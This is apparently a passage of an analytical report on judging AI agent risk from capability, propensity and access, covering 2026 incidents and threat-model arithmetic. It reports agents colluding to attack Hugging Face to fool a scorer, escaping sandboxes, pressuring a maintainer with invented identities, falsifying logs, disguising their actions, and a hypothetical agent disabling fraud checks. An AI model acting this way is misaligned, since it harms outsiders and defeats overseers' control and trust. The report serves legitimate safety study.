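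Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review for an agent that automates a single task, and continuous monitoring with a means of override for a highly autonomous one. They also note that adding tools, memory or users can change an agent's scores even if the underlying model stays the same. The agent's description therefore needs updating whenever its set-up changes.

A modest ability with wide access can do more harm than a great ability without it. Suppose a shop lets an unremarkable agent issue refunds. Forty copies each handle 500 refunds a day, one refund in 200 is wrong, and each mistake costs $80. The loss is

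40 × 500 × 1/200 × $80 = $8,000 a day.

If nobody checks for 30 days, the shop loses $240,000. A daily check that reverses nine in ten mistakes would reduce the loss to $24,000. If the agent can only draft refunds for a clerk, the shop loses nothing until the clerk approves one, however capable the agent is. The forty copies are also likely to share the same weaknesses, so a customer who finds a false story that fools one copy can probably use it on all of them.

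Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also reject the idea that more capable AI is simply more dangerous. They consider capability, autonomy, access and persistence together when assessing harm that a system causes by acting on its own. They add that limited systems can be hard to control when people deploy them widely or connect them to important decisions. This matters most for harms that need little skill, such as the refund errors, because an agent that can't hack won't break into a well-defended bank, whatever permissions it has elsewhere.

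### The attack on Hugging Face

In three sets of incidents in 2026, agents caused trouble outside the tests they were taking, which lets us examine their capability, propensity and access. The largest began in July, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days.

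Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit couldn't be exploited in the intended way, so they looked for other ways to get a passing score. METR concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand the scoring program so they could fool it, not to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scoring program in their written reasoning. But 89 also expressed interest in solutions or in private records of other attempts, so the motives overlapped. AI models classified the reasoning, and METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

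The agents didn't need the attack to get a good score. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. According to METR, OpenAI wasn't using any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting what they had.

The agents were skilled enough to break into a real company's systems. METR thinks that together they reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a lot of time. So testing one agent alone could have understated what the group could do.

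The agents' propensity to join in also contributed to the attack. OpenAI had instructed them to use only one specified flaw, and METR found that they recognised the attack as out of scope. Yet of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined. The agents could see one another's messages and assign one another tasks, so their decisions weren't independent. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls highly persistent. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how other models would behave.

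Several things gave the agents access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and the agents shared an internal service that didn't isolate its users from one another. Somebody had left working credentials for Hugging Face exposed online. Some agents had enough budget to run for days.

The attack probably needed all three. Less capable agents would have failed to get in, agents that respected their instructions wouldn't have tried, and properly isolated agents couldn't have reached Hugging Face. So it makes no sense to attribute, say, 60% of the incident to capability. It is more useful to identify the factor OpenAI could most easily have removed, which was probably access.

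The incident also shows why an agent shouldn't be able to edit its own log. METR found that agents had put false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, in small experiments with hiding their actions. It saw no large-scale falsification but couldn't rule it out. The investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and had to rely on AI models to read most of the material. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the attackers ran on.

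### Incidents during tests of Anthropic's models

Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* mentions that agents at both Anthropic and OpenAI broke out of their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, and acted maliciously on the open internet to achieve their objectives.

Access is the clearest contributor to these incidents, since agents that couldn't reach the internet couldn't have done anything on it. Breaking out of a sandbox also takes some capability, though how much depends on how well the testers had sealed it. Such incidents are weaker evidence of propensity. If a model is told to break into a target and mistakes a real company for part of the exercise, the attack shows what it does when asked to hack. If it recognizes that the company is real and carries on, the attack shows that it is willing to harm outsiders to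 complete a task. News of a breakout alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because readers also need to know the model's instructions and its reasoning at the time.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July, while testing seven models on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

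The 19 actions took place in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. A model that did most of the runs could take most of the actions without being more prone to them, so a fair comparison needs each model's rate, which AISI gives enough detail to work out.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
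| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

If the runs were independent and Mythos 5 and Sol had the same underlying rate, a difference at least this large would occur only about 2% of the time. But the runs weren't independent. AISI says most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, and that later agents reused accounts and material that earlier ones had left behind. Suppose six of the nine Mythos 5 runs only continued what earlier runs had started. Without those six, Mythos 5 has 3 cases in 37 runs and Sol has 1 in 35, a difference that chance could easily produce.

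The absence of incidents also offers only limited reassurance, because the 44 runs were split among five models, or about nine each. A model that misbehaved in 20% of its runs would still have a 13% chance of completing nine without an incident.

A fair comparison of rates also requires runs with the same network, instructions, time limit and tools. In some runs, errors in AISI's instructions made it appear to the agent that solving the task required going beyond its scope. If Mythos 5 had more of those runs, or more runs after earlier agents had left material online, its rate would be higher for reasons unrelated to its propensity.

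AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, so no agent had to break out of its sandbox. The agents' capability is harder to judge because their most serious attempts failed. In those attempts they planned skillfully and persisted, but a human reviewer was enough to stop the worst one.

The agent's propensity is the most striking part. When people challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. But nobody had told it not to contact outsiders either. According to AISI's technical report, quoted on Willison's weblog, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

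### Bad configuration or harmful diligence

These incidents could be ordinary configuration failures. Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* takes AISI's report as a sign of lax testing safeguards, and there is plenty of evidence for this. AISI left the internet open and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. OpenAI's agents could communicate through a shared service, and agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the open internet during tests. Better isolation would probably have prevented all three incidents, whatever the models tended to do.

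But an open internet connection doesn't explain what the agents did with it, such as inventing people to lobby a software maintainer. AISI enabled the internet for the whole evaluation, yet one model accounted for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions. AISI also says its faulty instructions don't fully explain the unsanctioned actions, because in some runs the agent acted this way even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

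The incidents could also show capable systems pursuing assigned tasks in harmful ways, without any hostile aim. AISI says the agent acted fundamentally to complete its task. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", which suggests the genies in stories who grant a wish in a way the wisher never intended. This reading fits the agents' written reasoning and explains why the incidents often began with tasks that were impossible or seemed so. Models in the propensity tests similarly turned to a forbidden tool when the permitted one kept failing.

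The second reading needs adjusting to fit the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit particular flaws, but they pursued a passing score instead. Some also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Many of these agents thought they had already spoiled their chances of passing and had little to lose, but a drive to finish their own tasks wouldn't have led them to volunteer. In 21 of the 100 cases that METR sampled, the agents' reasoning mentioned helping other agents or the group. Testing agents one at a time would miss motives that appear only when they can communicate.

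Both readings can be true, because bad configuration explains how the agents were able to act and task pursuit explains why they did. Better-sealed tests would solve the problem if configuration were the only cause. But if the agents' way of pursuing tasks also matters, the same behaviour could appear in ordinary work, where a company may be unable to seal an agent off because it needs the internet and the company's accounts to be useful. The second reading is therefore worth taking seriously, even though the incidents happened in unusual tests with the filters off.

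The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that could help distinguish between the explanations, including which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's agreement with OpenAI left out the last two. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot. That is a fair judgement of how far agents can go when capability, propensity and access coincide, but we can't infer from it how often all three will.

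### How capability widens access

One objection to separating capability from access is that capability tends to increase access, because people trust capable systems with more. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that people are increasingly entrusting agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. An employer might give a reliable agent more permissions, as they would a reliable clerk, and each new permission may be sensible on its own. But this kind of access, like political power, depends on other people's willingness to grant it.

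Capable AI systems can also find access that nobody meant to give them. For example, OpenAI didn't plan to give its agents a channel between them or a route into Hugging Face. Running many copies makes such discoveries much more likely. If each agent has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, there is an 86% chance that at least one agent in a test of 20,000 will find one. If that agent can tell the others, they don't need to find it themselves.

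A deployment description should therefore cover both the access people have granted and the access the system could obtain if it tried. Establishing the second requires testing whether a model can break out, preferably using one at least as capable as the model in use. The results can go out of date when a new model arrives, even if permissions stay the same. AISI says it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

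Capability and access often rise together, as the objection shows, but people can prevent this. Since the July incident, AISI has been building finer network controls into its simulated networks, and it now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. The next models it tests may well be more capable than Mythos 5 and start with less access.

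## Combining the findings into a judgement of risk

Harm usually requires several things to be true at once, so findings about a system's ability, tendencies, autonomy and access each cover only part of the risk. A threat model connects these findings by describing a specific route to harm, including the actor, steps, target and defences, which helps people see which findings matter.

In 2023 Toby Shevlane and colleagues divided the testing of models for extreme risks into dangerous capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could do serious harm, and alignment evaluations, which measure how disposed it is to use its capabilities harmfully. Both describe the model, so a judgement of risk also requires facts about its deployment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to discuss how to combine this information.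 Scenario building maps the causal path from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation puts figures on how likely and how severe the harm is. On this view a capability is a source of risk rather than a risk in itself, because whether it leads to harm also depends on the circumstances.

### An invented agent at a bank

In one hypothetical threat model, a bank uses an agent to maintain its payment software. Fraud checks keep blocking the agent's test payments, so the agent gets around the permission system and switches the checks off. Thieves then empty some accounts before anyone notices.

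For this to happen, the agent must be able to defeat the permission system (capability), be inclined to do so when something blocks its work (tendency), and be connected to the live payment machines (access). The bank's monitoring must also fail to stop it (safeguard failure). All the figures below are invented.

| | Original model | More capable model | More capable model that also evades monitoring |
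|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the capability | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of the harmful tendency | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance of access | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chance of harm | 0.0005 | 0.00225 | 0.009 |
| The same, in words | 1 in 2,000 | About 1 in 440 | About 1 in 110 |

The chance of harm is the product of the four figures above it. Raising the chance of capability from 0.2 to 0.9 makes harm 4.5 times as likely, and raising it to 1 would make harm only five times as likely. But if the more capable model is also four times as likely to evade the monitoring, harm becomes eighteen times as likely, and changing only the capability figure would underestimate the chance of harm by a factor of four.

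Multiplying works only if each figure is a conditional probability, meaning the chance of one thing given that the earlier ones are true:

P(harm) = P(C) × P(T | C) × P(A | C, T) × P(F | C, T, A)

The letters stand for capability, tendency, access and safeguard failure, and the vertical bar means "given". The last figure must therefore be the chance that the monitoring fails against an agent that can defeat the permission system, is inclined to, and can reach the live machines. If the bank measured how often the monitoring missed ordinary mistakes by last year's agent, the true figure could be much higher.

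Testers can check whether evasion improves along with other skills. In the test described earlier, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at exploiting flaws but hardly better at avoiding detection. This result is closer to the middle column of the table than to the last, though the next model could be different.

Safeguards can also fail together. If two monitoring programs each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks will get past both. But if both programs run on the same AI model, and half of each one's misses come from a blind spot they share, about 5% will get past both. Treating the programs as independent would then underestimate the chance that both miss an attack by a factor of about five.

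A probability of harm also needs a unit. The 1 in 2,000 is for one bank. If a hundred banks used the same model and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one suffered the harm would be 4.9%. But capability and tendency belong to the model, so they may well be present at every bank or at none. If only access and safeguards vary independently between banks, the chance falls to just under 1%, but if any bank is harmed, about five would be on average.

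### Methods from older industries

Engineers have calculated risks like this for decades. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by breaking the accident into smaller failures and combining their probabilities. Jackson and colleagues point out that the method assumes engineers can identify most failures in advance, which is a poor assumption for AI systems that people use in open-ended settings.

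A risk calculation therefore covers only the routes that someone thought of. The same bank could also lose money because its agent is bad at arithmetic, which the four-part route above leaves out. One framework that Jackson and colleagues describe is meant to reduce such gaps by including hazards from incompetence as well as competence, and by working backwards from possible harms as well as forwards from abilities.

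A Bayesian network is a diagram of which factors influence which others, with conditional probabilities attached. It accounts for dependence between factors, whereas simpler models of hacking risk often treat them as independent. It also lets people update their estimates when a new test result or incident comes in. But the probabilities are hard to supply. A network of ten yes-or-no factors, each influenced by all the earlier ones, needs 1,023 of them, and it is hard to get reliable estimates from experts for even a few.

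### Whether long chains make danger look too small

Critics often complain that long chains of estimates bias these calculations downwards. Someone who is reluctant to call anything nearly certain might give each of ten steps an 80% chance, which makes the whole chain 11% likely. If the right figure for each step were 97%, the chain would be 74% likely.

People may also estimate the probability of each step without assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. If an agent has already got past the bank's permission system, the bank's security is probably worse than expected, so its monitoring is more likely to fail too. A chain also describes only one route to harm. If there are 20 independent routes, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%.

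The complaint is right about these mistakes, but a single overall guess isn't necessarily better. Each added detail can make a story about AI taking over seem more believable, even though it can only make the whole story less likely. Writing out the steps helps to counteract this. A chain of steps can also make danger look too large, for example if it leaves out a defence that the harm would have to get past. A useful check is to estimate each step again, assuming all the earlier ones have happened, and then compare the product with a direct estimate of the whole. If the two differ by a factor of ten, it is worth finding out why before using either.

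### What a missing ability can establish

If a harm requires an ability that a system lacks, the system can't cause the harm by that route, whatever its tendencies and access. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. At the bank, if testing leaves only a 1% chance that the system has the required ability, the chance of this harm can't be above 1%, even if the other three conditions are certain to hold.

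When a system fails a well-run test for a dangerous ability, the result can be strong evidence that it is safe from one kind of accident or misuse. If it passes, a claim of safety needs other evidence. Passing doesn't by itself show that the system is dangerous, since it may rarely tend to use the ability harmfully and the safeguards may work.

An inability argument also depends on how hard testers tried to bring the ability out. Say the chance of capability is 20% before the test, and a system without the ability never passes. If skilled testers would get a capable system to pass 90% of the time, a failure lowers the chance of capability to

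(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%.

If less skilled testers would detect an existing ability only half the time, their failure to find it lowers the probability that the system has it to 11%. The argument that the system lacks the ability also has to be made again when someone gives the system new tools or further training, because either may supply what was missing.

Tests of behaviour also give only a lower bound on the worst a system might do, since nobody can try every situation. If an agent behaves well in 300 independent runs, testers can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1% of runs like those. But at a rate just below 1%, an agent that does 50,000 runs a year would still misbehave nearly 500 times. The 1% limit may not hold if real use includes situations that the tests didn't.

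In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic combines claims about its models' abilities, their tendencies and its own safeguards. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious things without anyone noticing. It then claims that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment (tendencies at odds with what the developer intended) throughout its behaviour that Anthropic doesn't already know about. Finally, it claims that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from such misalignment.

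The safeguards would therefore give only modest assurance in that case, so most of it has to come from the two earlier claims. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes. Recognising tests could undermine both claims, since a model could hide an ability and also behave better than usual. If each claim had a 5% chance of being wrong, both would be wrong 1 time in 400 if the errors were independent, but 1 time in 20 if the same cause produced all of them.

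### How company thresholds turn capabilities into duties

AI companies try to decide in advance what they will do if a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, and when a company finds that a model has reached one, it is supposed to tighten security, do more testing or restrict the model's release.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, because it couldn't rule out that the model would reach Critical, its highest level for hacking. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model at that level. It planned to limit Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Astra still had those abilities, so the case for releasing it depended on who could use them and whether the refusals would hold.

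Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons separate help with known weapons from help with novel ones. Its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 stated that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Yet Anthropic judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2, the level for novel weapons. Both statements can be true, but someone who heard only the second might think the model was of no use to attackers. Anthropic also updated its definition of the novel-weapons threshold between risk reports, so a verdict that a model is below it means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

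Whether a company has met a duty to build safeguards needs to be tested separately. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to find jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. It built an automated system for this, compared it with the outsiders' work on its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026, and marked the goal as completed in October. This is useful evidence of how hard Anthropic has looked for weaknesses, but it doesn't show how many remain or how often a determined attacker would find one.

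### Acting on capability alone

Shevlane and colleagues recommended treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. This means acting before anyone has measured how likely misuse or misalignment is.

One reason to do so is that tendencies are hard to measure. As the tests of forbidden tools showed, a model's behaviour can change a great deal when researchers rename a tool or add pressure. The bank estimated the harmful tendency at 0.05. If the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.5, the chance of harm from the most capable model could be anywhere from about 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 11. Access can also change suddenly, because a thief who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer's filters. If the harm is irreversible,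 waiting to see how a model behaves in use could reveal the danger too late to prevent it.

The main drawback of restricting models based on capability alone is false alarms. If 30 of 100 models cross a threshold, and five of those 30 would cause serious harm without restrictions, restricting all 30 catches those five but restricts the other 25 unnecessarily. Unnecessary restrictions are especially harmful in computer security, where defenders need the same abilities as attackers. A company that restricts too many harmless models may also have a harder time getting people to accept the next restriction.

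Thresholds can also lead companies to overlook how a model is used. The shop's refund agent in the earlier example would never cross one, yet it could lose $240,000 in a month. A threshold that restricts only public release wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test.

These objections are better arguments against relying on thresholds alone than against having them. A company whose model scores low should still check what the model can access and what happens when it makes mistakes.

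### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A finding from November 2026 shows how much more evidence can be needed before a measured improvement supports a conclusion about danger. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, examined whether AI was speeding up AI research and development (R&D) at Anthropic.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

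The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which compares models with one another, not with people. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have been growing at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR judged overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis, and an estimate of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.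 The confidence interval doesn't cover these choices of method, so the estimate of 1.9 is much less certain than the interval implies. The results are stronger evidence that progress has sped up than that its rate has doubled.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but warned that this figure was very uncertain. If it means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

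Anthropic's employees gave a much larger figure in informal polls, estimating that the newest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. The two figures could both be right. If AI did half the necessary work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would take 54% as long, so the company would work about 1.8 times as fast.

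### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can't check most of the reasons behind METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the removed material.

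ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, on the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster. This is a sensible reason to keep some details secret. But secrecy also suits a company that was about to sell shares to the public, and readers can't judge how much of the missing evidence had to be withheld.

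METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and badly framed questions. An outside group with access to the evidence can catch such faults even if the public can't see all of it, though readers then have to trust the group's judgement.

### From faster progress to danger

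Anthropic has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a company can reach it by making two years of progress, at the baseline rate, in one year. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, didn't seem to have met the threshold by itself. The next day, it said in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

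A model can meet the threshold without being dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed their early-warning threshold on 15 July, yet agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. An early warning is supposed to come before the danger, and an argument from the 1.9-fold acceleration to serious harm needs several more premises.

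1. The faster progress continues or speeds up further.
2. It extends to the abilities that a particular harm requires.
3. Safety work and outside defences don't speed up enough to keep pace.
4. The resulting systems have harmful tendencies, or someone misuses them.
5. Those systems or people have the access they need, and the safeguards fail.

There is some evidence for premise 1. Infobae reports that METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and wasn't confident in this conclusion. Premise 2 is less certain because the index mostly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check. Skill at programming probably carries over to hacking, but it may not help much with work in a biology laboratory. The measured acceleration is not direct evidence for premise 4, and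 whether premise 5 holds depends on the deployment.

Speed matters most for premise 3. If each major advance in capability takes 12 months, and developers need six months to build and test safeguards for it, the safeguards are ready six months before the next advance. If advances come 1.9 times as fast, each takes 6.3 months, and the margin shrinks to about ten days.

| Speed of progress | Time between advances | Safeguards take 6 months | Safeguards take 4 months |
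|---|---|---|---|
| Original rate | 12 months | 6 months early | 8 months early |
| 1.5 times as fast | 8 months | 2 months early | 4 months early |
| 1.9 times as fast | 6.3 months | About 10 days early | 2.3 months early |
| 2.8 times as fast | 4.3 months | 1.7 months late | About 9 days early |

Within METR's interval, therefore, safeguards could be ready comfortably early or arrive too late. If AI also speeds up safety work by half, as in the last column, they are ready in time throughout the interval. An estimate of capability growth alone can't determine the margin, so it would be useful to measure next how much AI has sped up testing, monitoring and security.

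Anthropic's policy has some plans for protecting that margin. According to Zinner, these include recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for threats from employees and AI systems. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check when the training would otherwise have begun, or whether the company follows the 14-day rule. In the example above, a six-week delay would add 1.4 months to the margin for one model. Later models would need their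 own delays, or faster work on safeguards, to get the same benefit.
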